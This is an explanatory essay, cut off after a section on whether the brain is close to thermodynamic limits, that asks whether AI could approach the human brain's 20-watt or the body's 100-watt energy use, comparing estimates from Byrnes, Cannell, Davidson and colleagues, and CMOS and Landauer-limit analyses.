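# Whether AI could become far more energy efficient, given that human intelligence runs on about 100 watts

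## What the comparison with 100 watts measures

The energy efficiency of artificial intelligence (AI) is the amount of useful work an AI system does per unit of energy. Researchers and journalists often compare it with that of people. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100, while the data centres that house large AI systems, with their thousands of specialised processors, draw hundreds of megawatts. Some people infer from this gap that AI able to do a person's work could one day use at least a thousand times less energy than it does now.

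Writers still use the comparison regularly. *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (Riaz, *Scientific American*, September 2026) contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the "vast computing infrastructure and energy" that AI can need to reproduce a small part of what a brain does. *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) draws the same contrast. On its own, the comparison shows how fast each side uses energy but not how much work each does.

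### Units

A joule (J) is a unit of energy. A watt (W) is a rate of energy use, one joule per second, so a 20 W brain uses 20 joules every second and 72,000 in an hour. Electricity meters measure energy in kilowatt-hours. One kilowatt-hour is the energy used at 1,000 W for an hour, or 3.6 million joules, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kilowatt-hours. A megawatt is a million watts and a gigawatt is a billion. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a fall of three orders of magnitude leaves a thousandth of the original.

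A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a unit of computing work, such as a single multiplication or addition. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. Dividing FLOP/s by watts gives FLOP per joule, the number of operations a chip performs for each joule it uses. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, a 2023 paper, lists Frontier, the fastest supercomputer at the time, at 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 megawatts. That is about 80 billion FLOP per joule.

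Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that combine an input with a very large set of stored numbers, called parameters, to produce an output. Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters on data. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training a model uses energy once, while inference uses energy every time somebody uses the model.

### Where 20 watts and 100 watts come from

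The brain gets nearly all its energy by burning glucose with oxygen, so physiologists can calculate its power from how much oxygen it uses. They measure how much the blood's oxygen content falls as it passes through the brain, and multiply that by the rate of blood flow. The physiologist Seymour Kety used this method to get a figure of 3.5 millilitres of oxygen per 100 grams of brain per minute. *Where Is the Oxygen?*, a review of brain metabolism, quotes him as saying that this is about 50 millilitres a minute for the whole brain, or about 20% of the oxygen the resting body needs.

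A millilitre of oxygen releases roughly 20 joules in the body, so Kety's figure corresponds to about 17 W. The review *Synapses* gives 49 millilitres a minute for the brain and 250 for a resting 70-kilogram adult, or 16 W and 83 W by the same conversion. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* starts from food energy instead and puts the brain's needs at about 400 kilocalories a day, or 19 W. *Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021) uses the customary 20 W, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses 12 W. The differences between these brain estimates hardly matter for an argument about orders of magnitude.

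The figure for the body is even more approximate. Basal metabolism is the energy a person uses while awake but completely at rest, and total expenditure adds digestion and movement. The FAO, the food and agriculture agency of the United Nations, tabulates measurements of both for American adults. Researchers measure total expenditure by having people drink water that contains rare isotopes of hydrogen and oxygen, then inferring energy use from how fast the isotopes leave the body.

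| Adults aged 20 to 30, normal weight | Basal | Total over the day |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7.4 million J a day (86 W) | 12.7 million J a day (147 W) |
| Women | 5.7 million J a day (66 W) | 10.2 million J a day (118 W) |

So for both groups, 100 W is a little above the resting rate, which some writers take it to be, and a little below the daily average. It is close to the 97 W supplied by a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day.

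Which figure to use depends on what it is compared with. The brain's 20 W is best compared with the power of a processor and its memory, since these are the parts that compute. For a whole data centre, the body's 100 W is the better match, because the brain needs organs such as the lungs and liver to work, just as a processor needs cooling. The body's figure is also better for learning. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired computing, counts 20 W for thinking but 100 W for learning, because the entire body may help gather the information a person learns from. The review bases the 100 W on Henry's survey of basal metabolism, *Basal metabolic rate studies in humans*.

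One could also argue for a figure well below 20 W. Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, reviewed brain-imaging studies and concluded that goal-directed thinking uses only about 5% more energy than rest, which is 1 W out of 20. Raichle and Gusnard (2002), in *Appraising the brain's energy budget*, had already noted that the brain's energy use varies little with what a person is doing. The other 95% supports background activity. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), much of it goes to regulating the body, and at least half of the brain's total energy keeps neurons at the voltage from which they can fire. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* estimates that computing and communication together use about 3 W.

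Olin-Ammentorp objects to leaving out the brain's background energy use, because a brain cannot switch it off to talk. That seems right if the question is how much energy it takes to have a thinking brain at all. The 1 W figure applies instead to the question of how much energy a person saves by handing a task to a machine. The person still breathes and keeps warm, so almost all of the machine's electricity adds to the total energy used.

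### Four quantities under one name

The popular comparison uses power, which is the least informative of the four because it doesn't measure output. Balasubramanian notes that the computer he typed his article on needed 80 W, four times as much as his brain. A data centre draws millions of times more power than either, but it serves many people at once.

Energy per elementary operation is closer to what chip designers work on. For the brain, the operation usually counted is the arrival of one nerve pulse at a synapse, the junction between two neurons. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses (10^14 to 10^15) by an average firing rate of 0.7 pulses per second, divides by 20 W, and gets between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey that Olin-Ammentorp uses perform fewer operations per joule than the lower estimate, though some that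 calculate with 4-bit or 8-bit integers approach or pass it.

These estimates for the brain are uncertain. Quanta Magazine gives an average firing rate of 4 pulses per second, which would raise them nearly sixfold. It also reports that a pulse reaching a synapse triggers a release of signalling molecules only 20% of the time, so counting only successful transmissions would lower them fivefold. A synaptic event is also not equivalent to a FLOP. Olin-Ammentorp concedes that equating the two is reductive, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that rating a nervous system in FLOP/s may mismeasure it.

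A similar problem arises with chips, because a processor must fetch numbers before it can add them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 2 × 10^-14 joules for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 × 10^-9 joules for fetching them from memory, more than 60,000 times as much. A figure for energy per operation therefore means little unless we know whether it includes memory access.

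For most practical purposes, the relevant measure is the energy used per completed task, which is power multiplied by time. Suppose a task takes a person an hour. The brain uses 72,000 joules in that time and the whole body uses 360,000. A hypothetical processor that draws 700 W and finishes in two minutes uses 84,000 joules. That is slightly more than the brain uses and less than a quarter of what the body uses, although the processor draws 35 times the brain's power. If only one attempt in five succeeds, the processor uses an average of 420,000 joules per success, which is more than the body uses. The comparison also requires results of equal quality, and somebody has to check them. Researchers have developed the comparison furthest for language. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that human speech takes about 6 joules per word, which AI chips can match when they handle many users' requests together.

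Learning also takes energy. Olin-Ammentorp equates 25 years of human life with the training of a model with 10 billion parameters, and notes that leading models may have over a trillion. Training takes from millions to billions of watt-hours. At the upper end of that range, a person learns with less energy, but a developer can copy the trained model, while each new surgeon has to learn from the beginning. If a model that took a billion watt-hours to train answers a billion requests, training adds one watt-hour to each.

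### What each side leaves out

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) argue in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that comparisons of this kind are meaningful only with an explicit accounting boundary, a statement of which energy flows count. They prove that, under idealised conditions, a device supplied with blank memory from outside can fill it with information while giving off arbitrarily little heat, as long as the energy used to blank the memory isn't counted. Similarly, measuring only inference leaves out the energy used to train the model, just as measuring only an hour of an adult's thinking leaves out the energy that went into raising and educating that person.

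The 100 W figure for a human covers only the food energy that the body burns. It omits the fuel and fertiliser used to grow the food, the energy used to transport and cook it, and the heating and lighting of homes and workplaces. It also omits the tools people use. When Balasubramanian works at his desk, his body uses about 100 W and his computer uses another 80 W. People also burn energy when they aren't working, which for someone with a 40-hour week is another 128 hours.

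Figures for AI's energy use often cover only the chips. A data centre also needs electricity for cooling, networking and converting the supply to the voltages that chips use. Chips draw power even while they wait for requests. A full count would also include the energy used to manufacture the chips and train the model, including trial runs that developers abandon.

Accurate numbers can still bias the comparison in either direction. Comparing a chip's inference energy with a whole body's metabolism favours the machine, because it counts the energy used by the lungs but not the energy used to cool the chip. Comparing an entire data centre, including training, with the brain's 20 W favours the person. It is fair to compare a chip with a brain, or a data centre and its training runs with people and their upbringing, food and housing, but the result of one comparison does not settle the other.

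### Twenty years and one gigawatt

A body that runs at 100 W for 20 years uses about 17.5 MWh, and a brain at 20 W uses about 3.5 MWh. These totals assume a flat rate, but children are small and have a fast metabolism, and the brain's share of energy use changes with age. Accounting for this would not change either total by an order of magnitude. In 2021 Pontzer, Yamada and colleagues, in *Daily energy expenditure through the human life course*, analysed measurements of 6,421 people and found that one-year-olds use about 50% more energy than adults after adjustment for body size, and that this declines slowly to the adult level by about age 20. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives the brain's share of resting metabolism as roughly 87% in a newborn and 44% at the age of five, while Jamadar and colleagues say it is up to half at its early-childhood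 peak.

A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 10 million human bodies or 50 million brains. In 63 seconds it uses 17.5 MWh, as much as a body uses over a 20-year upbringing. Whether that is excessive depends on how much work it does. If 10 million people each work 40 hours a week, an average of about 2.4 million are working at any moment. A data centre running day and night would match the energy efficiency of those 10 million people, counting only the energy in their food, if it did as much work as the 2.4 million.

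Whether human-level AI could run on about 100 watts is hard to answer in 2026, because "human-level" has no agreed meaning. AI systems exceed people on some tasks and fail at others. Olin-Ammentorp noted in 2025 that language models matched or surpassed people at certain language tasks, but that good scores on standard tests did not consistently carry over to real use, and that the models had little ability to keep learning over long periods. Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether such systems are human-level, if one is thinking of exam questions and the other of holding a job for a year. An energy figure for human-level AI therefore has to come with a list of the tasks it covers.

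There are three competing views of the gap. The first is that the brain is evidence that capable intelligence can run on tens of watts, and that machines should get much closer to that figure. The second is that conventional digital silicon chips are approaching practical limits far above the theoretical minimum, the Landauer limit, so little room for savings remains. The third is that the premise is wrong, because AI already matches or beats people in energy per finished piece of work, at least for some kinds of work.

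## The view that the brain shows large savings are possible

People who expect AI's energy needs to fall a long way often treat the brain as an existence proof, a working example that settles whether something is possible at all. *Making BREAD*, a 2019 paper on AI modelled on biology, has a section with the heading "Existence Proof, Human Brains as Efficient Energy Consumers". In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

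1. Human-level cognition already exists, in a brain that runs on 20 W inside a body that runs on 100 W.
2. Nothing that physicists or engineers know of forbids them from building a machine that matches it.
3. The first AI able to do a person's cognitive work will come from developers who are aiming for capability and not for low energy use.
4. So the energy that such AI needs could fall a long way after it first appears.

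Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. But the argument also assumes that AI uses much more energy than a person to do the same work, and its supporters often leave this out. Critics who compare the energy used per finished task reject that assumption, and if they are right, there is no gap to close.

The second premise looks weaker if a machine has to copy the brain in detail. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculation by Stiefel and Coggan based on the energy use of a Swiss project to simulate a mouse brain. They concluded that imitating a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. Chiel and colleagues still recommend the brain as a model for saving energy, which is compatible with this calculation because engineers may be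 able to use the brain's methods without simulating its cells.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, doubts that large savings remain. He uses the physics of wires and switches to estimate the minimum energy that brains and computers need to compute.

Evidence from the past few years supports the third premise. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023) estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used over 1,000 MWh. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) estimated that training a leading model uses about 50,000 MWh, roughly 14,000 times what a brain uses in 20 years. Developers could have trained something like GPT-3 with less energy each year, but they mostly put their resources into larger models. They could do this because, as *Brain-inspired strategies for efficient artificial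 intelligence* (2026) points out, an AI company can add servers, while a brain has to fit inside a skull.

### Byrnes's case for modest hardware

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like algorithms, argues that the brain's work doesn't take an enormous amount of computing. If it did, the brain's low power use would be of little help to engineers. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he asks what it would take to run an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that people have had about three years to refine the method behind it since it became widely known, so he is estimating what energy use might be after that refinement rather than at the start.

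Byrnes takes the brain's computing as an upper bound and builds on a report by Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith multiplied the number of synapses (10^14 to 10^15) by how often a pulse crosses each one (0.1 to 1 times a second) and by 1 to 100 FLOP per crossing. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Byrnes thinks the evidence favours the low end of these ranges and settles on 10^14 FLOP/s as a generous ceiling.

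He suspects that the real requirement is perhaps 100 times lower still, though he admits he doesn't justify that number. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing so, which takes orders of magnitude longer. Simulating neurons is like simulating the calculator, and engineers who understood the brain's algorithm could run that algorithm directly instead. In 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to run a perfectly faithful software copy of it on a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster, but rougher copies had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. The same reasoning would answer Stiefel and Coggan if their figure assumes a detailed simulation.

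The Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gives 75% odds that one computer with this card is enough to run human-level AI at human speed. He gives 85% odds that a high-end gaming computer on sale in 2033 will run it at no less than a fifth of human speed. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 450 W. If he is right about this card, hardware that people already own could run such an AI on about 22 times the brain's power, or 4.5 times the body's, plus whatever the rest of the computer uses.

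Other estimates are far higher or lower. When Byrnes wrote, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had given a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human-level AI five years after the first one was demonstrated. That would take about 3,600 of the same cards and 1.6 megawatts. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knows of no written justification for that claim.

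A machine also has to store what it knows and read it quickly. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of that information 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised his upper estimate to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He did not change his odds, although 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory.

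Cannell raised a more serious objection in the discussion after the essay. Byrnes counts only the pulses that cross synapses, but a graphics processor reaches its top speed only when it multiplies full grids of numbers, including the zeros. Cannell calculates that a brain-like network would need about 10^17 FLOP/s on such hardware. He adds that a single copy would have to fetch about 10^14 bytes a second from memory, a hundred times what one card can manage. A hundred cards draw 45 kilowatts, as much power as 450 human bodies.

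Byrnes replied that the brain does not seem to get more thinking out of each FLOP than a language model does. By his rough count, GPT-3 needs about a tenth as many FLOP for one step as the brain's language areas need for a 0.3-second thought. Cannell's own count made the two roughly equal. Their main disagreement is over whether a compact model can do everything the brain does with a hundred trillion synapses, and nobody can settle that without building one. An operator could ease the memory problem by batching, or processing many users' requests together so that each fetch of the parameters serves all of them. But this works only while all the users share identical parameters.

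Byrnes also doubts the third premise. He thinks a startup or a university group might find the crucial algorithm and reach human level on whatever hardware it has. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that a new kind of AI would need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence, a belief he calls unusual. If he is right, the first human-level AI would use little energy, without further engineering to make it efficient.

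### Where the brain's low energy use comes from

Byrnes's biggest worry about his estimate is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a lot of computing, and will make up for it with more hardware. Neuroscientists have several candidates. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, Current Biology, 2026) groups them under architecture, signalling and learning.

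Signalling in the brain is sparse: few neurons are active at once. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* puts the firing rate of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, at about one pulse every ten seconds. Chiel and colleagues explain that a neuron in the areas used for thinking can receive signals from about 10,000 others, some of which are almost always active. This input keeps the neuron close to its firing threshold even when it is silent, so a small but significant signal can set it off. By contrast, Zador and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, perform multiplications with billions of parameters at every step, regardless of the input.

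The brain's wiring is also sparse. If every neuron in a network connects to every other, doubling the number of neurons quadruples the connections and the energy use. If each neuron keeps a fixed number of connections, doubling the neurons only doubles the energy use. Chiel and colleagues report that energy use grows with the square of the number of neurons on graphics processors but in direct proportion to it in brains, so the brain's advantage would increase with the size of the network.

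AI developers already use a coarse kind of sparsity in "mixture of experts" models, which pass each piece of text through only some of their parameters. Matching the brain's sparsity is harder, because graphics processors are poorly suited to scattered, irregular work and engineers do not yet know how to make artificial networks function with so little activity. The Transmitter also attributes the brain's efficiency to its tolerance of noise. The brain works despite unreliable synapses, whereas digital chips use energy to make errors extremely rare.

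The main architectural difference is where the memory is. A synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch its parameters from somewhere else. Cannell, quoted by Byrnes, estimates that a 2022 graphics processor could perform about 1,000 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory. In a brain-like design the ratio is close to one. Zador and colleagues suggest stacking memory and processors in three dimensions so that data travels less far. Such stacks are hard to cool, but progress on sparsity would make stacking easier because sparse activity gives off less heat per unit of volume.

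Brains also reuse their circuits. Feedback connections from higher to lower areas of the cortex are at least as numerous as the forward ones, which lets the brain go over the same input several times. Zador and colleagues say that current AI makes up for its lack of feedback by adding more layers, which wastes memory and energy. Developers still do this because, according to the 2023 NeuroAI paper, nobody has an efficient way to work out which connections in a network with feedback contributed to a good result, and without that the network is difficult to train.

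Learning in the brain is mostly local and continual. A synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the neurons it connects, while the usual method for training AI passes error signals back through the entire network. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, can record an event after one or a few exposures, and replay during sleep gradually transfers it to the cortex. This lets a person add new knowledge without losing the old. Most AI models stop learning when training ends, so developers have to retrain or replace them to update the information they contain.

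Practice seems to reduce the energy the brain uses for a task. Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, measured glucose inside the neurons of mice before and after the mice learned several tasks. The neurons used significantly less fuel per task afterwards. The researchers note that such direct measurements are still scarce, and theirs come from mice.

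It is less clear that continual learning would save energy in AI. If every copy of a model learned from its own experience, the copies would soon have different parameters, and operators would lose much of the saving from batching. Continual learning would save the most energy where it replaced repeated training of whole models.

Toyoizumi and colleagues note that the brain's energy use stays steady during rest and effort. They hypothesize that the brain may put its background activity to use, and so need less energy when it has to respond to the world. They recommend borrowing such principles where they help, but advise against imitating biology for its own sake.

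None of this shows how much energy AI could save. Wang wrote in 2026 that it remains unclear why the brain is so efficient, even though researchers have described its signals and connections extensively. An engineer who adds sparsity to a chip therefore cannot predict how much of the brain's advantage the chip will gain.

### The estimate of 13 orders of magnitude

Some researchers think better software alone could save far more energy than matching the brain's efficiency would. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate the room for improvement in effective compute, which counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware. An algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computation adds one order of magnitude. They describe their work as a rough research note.

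Their calculation starts with an estimate that everything a person learns in a lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP. They then assume that training a future model, which they call GPT-6, takes 10^29 FLOP, based on the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 being as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation in the model is as useful as one in the brain, matching the efficiency of human learning would reduce the computation needed for training by a factor of 10^5.

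They give several reasons for adding another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain itself. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Brains also face biological constraints, and people can share knowledge only through language. Evolution searched blindly for its designs, and people vary a good deal in ability, which suggests that the typical brain is far from the best possible. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

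The first five orders of magnitude depend on a model that was hypothetical at the time. The largest published estimate for a real training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the computation of a human lifetime rather than 100,000 times. Using that estimate changes the range to roughly 7 to 15 orders and lowers the midpoint to below 11. Leading developers often keep their training figures secret, so the true maximum may be higher.

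The 500-fold gap is uncertain because it depends on how much computing a brain does. Spread over 25 years, 10^24 FLOP is about 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 13 times Byrnes's ceiling. At the other extreme, Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency* reports a 2026 model's estimate that the brain can perform at most 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The table compares each figure with the training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

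| Estimate of the brain's computing | FLOP in 25 years | The training run by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 10^14 FLOP/s | 8 × 10^22 | about 6,000 times larger |
| Davidson and colleagues, about 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 | 500 times larger |
| Neuroscience News, 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^27 | a tenth as large |

If the highest estimate were right, AI training would already use less computation than a human upbringing. That estimate is an outlier and describes a maximum, so it deserves less weight than the other two. The figures in the last column still span more than four orders of magnitude, nearly as much as the five-order gap Davidson and colleagues began with. None of the three estimates includes whatever computing evolution did to shape the brain.

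The other 4 to 12 orders of magnitude make up most of the total, and the evidence for them is weaker. Davidson and colleagues took the range from work that Davidson had not yet published. Eight orders of magnitude below the computation in a human lifetime is 10^16 FLOP, which an RTX 4090 performs in two minutes. With today's methods, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each fragment of text, so 10^16 FLOP would train a 10-billion-parameter model on about 170,000 fragments, the length of a novel. An AI that reached human level with so little computation would have to learn in a way that neither people nor current models do. That may be possible, but the existence of brains is not evidence for it.

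Byrnes is otherwise optimistic about efficiency, but he expects little savings in running an AI from improving on the brain's design. He thinks dropping functions an AI doesn't need, such as smell, would save about a factor of two. Narrow tasks provide some evidence against him. The AI researcher Paul Christiano observed in 2018 that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess much better than any person. Byrnes finds this plausible, since a chess program needs perhaps 50 million parameters and a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Evolution never selected animals for chess, and it hardly selected people for science or programming either. But chess has fixed rules and a small board, so it is weak evidence about work that requires broad knowledge.

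Reading the 13 orders of magnitude as an energy saving has two further problems. The estimate is mainly about training, and a model that took little energy to train could still take a lot to run. The estimate also measures how far software could raise capability on the same hardware. Energy use would fall by the same factor only if developers held capability fixed and used the entire gain to reduce computation, which they have not done so far.

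### What an existence proof establishes

The brain shows that the laws of physics allow human-level cognition on 20 W, at least in a machine that grows from living cells and takes two decades to train. Silicon chips may or may not be able to do the same. Neurons are slow, and the brain compensates with an immense number of connections that take few resources to grow. A company that ran its chips as slowly as neurons would need many more of them for the same output, and chips are expensive to make. Silicon also has advantages. Byrnes thinks that the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, exists largely to compensate for slow signals, so a chip would not need one.

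The brain's example also doesn't show when such savings could be achieved. Zador and colleagues aim for an AI supercomputer in 10 to 20 years that matches today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt. They think this will require combining all the brain's methods and mass-producing chips designed for them. They base their hope partly on the Human Genome Project, which beat its long-term goals, but they warn that five-year forecasts tend to be too optimistic.

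Flight is the usual parallel, because birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, compared the energy efficiency of two animals and ten flying machines. It measured the distance each travelled per unit of energy, and that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass. The table gives its central estimates for five of the twelve.

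| Flyer | Mass × distance per joule (kg·m) | Distance per kilojoule (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer (1903) | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

Whether animals or aircraft fly more efficiently depends on the measure. For moving mass, the Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft weighing about 75 kilograms, is some 50 times as efficient as the albatross. For distance alone, the butterfly is more than 200 times as efficient as the Zephyr, mainly because it weighs so little. The wind also helps the albatross, and AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* notes that the bird's speed depends heavily on it. AI Impacts calls the comparison weak evidence because the sample is small and neither evolution nor the engineers were maximising these two measures.

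The history still shows how long such improvements can take. In 1903 the albatross was about 50 times as efficient as the Wright Flyer at moving mass. Anyone who argued from this that aircraft could improve 50-fold would have been right, but no machine in the sample matched the bird until the Zephyr S, more than a century later. The 747-400 is about 15 times as efficient as the Wright Flyer, and the albatross is still almost four times as efficient as the 747. Airlines chose aircraft for speed and large payloads.

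AI companies may make a similar choice. When Cannell brought up the brain's energy efficiency, Byrnes answered that hardly anyone would notice if a chip used 1,000 times as much energy as a brain for the same work. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $2 an hour, much less than the minimum wage where he lives.

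## The view that conventional chips have little room left

People who doubt that chips can become much more efficient start from the least energy that physics allows an operation to use. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for any machine that erases information, and chips now use millions of times more than that. But practical estimates for conventional chips, meaning digital silicon chips that erase information as they compute, leave room for only a 10- to 1,000-fold improvement.

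### The least energy a bit can cost

Suppose a memory cell holds one bit, either 0 or 1. To erase the bit, a machine sets the cell to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states of the cell become one. The laws of physics don't allow the difference between those states to disappear, so it must pass to the cell's surroundings, where it ends up as heat in the random motion of nearby atoms.

Physicists calculate the amount of heat from entropy. A system that is equally likely to be in any of W states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln is the natural logarithm. The cell's entropy is k ln 2 before the erasure and k ln 1, or zero, afterwards. Under the second law of thermodynamics total entropy never falls, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. To gain that much at temperature T, they have to absorb kT ln 2 of heat.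 At a room temperature of 300 kelvin this is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Rolf Landauer published the principle in 1961, and physicists call kT ln 2 the Landauer limit. At this limit, one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Cooling the chip lowers the limit but doesn't save energy overall, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

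Davidson and colleagues used the limit to estimate how far hardware could improve. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits. Allowing for some intermediate steps, they assumed about 10 erasures per FLOP. At 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, the maximum is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. They estimated that chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

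Ten erasures is very few. An ordinary multiplier contains at least dozens of logic gates, and most gates lose information. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one. To use only ten erasures, a circuit would have to keep nearly all its intermediate results until it could undo the steps that produced them.

Reversible computing applies this idea to the whole machine. An adder that takes in 5 and 3 and puts out only 8 loses information, because 6 and 2 would give the same result. If it also puts out the 5, it loses nothing, because subtracting 5 from 8 gives back the 3. A computer that worked only in such steps would erase nothing, so the Landauer limit would not apply to it. But it would need extra circuitry to hold the intermediate results, and it would have to run slowly, because a machine can recover the energy in its circuits only by charging and discharging them gradually.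 Davidson and colleagues accept that reversible computers, if they prove possible, could go beyond their ceiling.

### The practical limit for transistors

Nearly all processors use a transistor technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor). Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such processors could ever become. Ho and Erdil worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They assumed a chip that multiplies 4-bit numbers, since lower precision takes less energy, and they added up two costs:

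energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The first bracket is the energy that transistors use to switch on or off. The second is the energy needed to charge the wires between them. A wire's capacitance is how much charge it takes up for each volt. Transistors also leak a little current when idle, but the researchers calculated that this leakage would hardly affect the result.

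They gave each quantity a range, from the most optimistic value they found plausible to a cautious one.

| Quantity | Range at the limit | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | about 30 in a bare 4-bit multiplier |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads | 2 × 10^-10 in today's chips |
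| Wire length per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | about 240 in a 2022 chip |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | about 0.7 V in today's chips |

Voltage has the largest effect on the energy used by the wires, because that energy rises with the square of the voltage. In theory transistors can still switch at 0.036 V, but at that voltage a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues judged that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the energy savings. Capacitance has also been hard to reduce. In the industry roadmaps they checked, it stayed at about the same value per metre from 2007 to 2022.

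They then drew random values from these ranges many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, Nvidia's leading data-centre processor at the time, they converted it to 16-bit operations. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16, which gave 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12. Its successors could therefore become about 207 times as efficient, though the researchers gave even odds that progress would stop before that point. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times.

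The estimate is optimistic in one respect. It leaves out most of the energy spent on memory, because it treats the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits as typical of the whole chip. By the paper's own figures, fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 500 times as much energy as an operation on it. Chips could achieve the full 207-fold gain only on work that rarely uses main memory, or if the energy needed for memory access fell at the same rate.

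By design, the estimate excludes reversible logic, analog computing, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory. Davidson and colleagues accept its figure of about two orders of magnitude as the limit for current technology, and expect the other four or so to require different technology. The chips now on sale may therefore be near their limits even if engineers could eventually build much more efficient ones.

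### Whether the brain is close to the limit

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at its temperature. He attributed this to neurons having to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of their fibres before they can fire again. He contrasted the brain with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, which may be close to 100% efficient but which evolution had over 1.5 billion years to refine.

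Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. Cannell thinks that how close the brain is to the practical limit of efficiency matters for how fast AI could improve after it matches people. If the brain were a million times less efficient than that limit, chips could still improve by about that factor after matching it. If the brain is already near the limit, engineers will have made most of the possible gains by the time chips match it.

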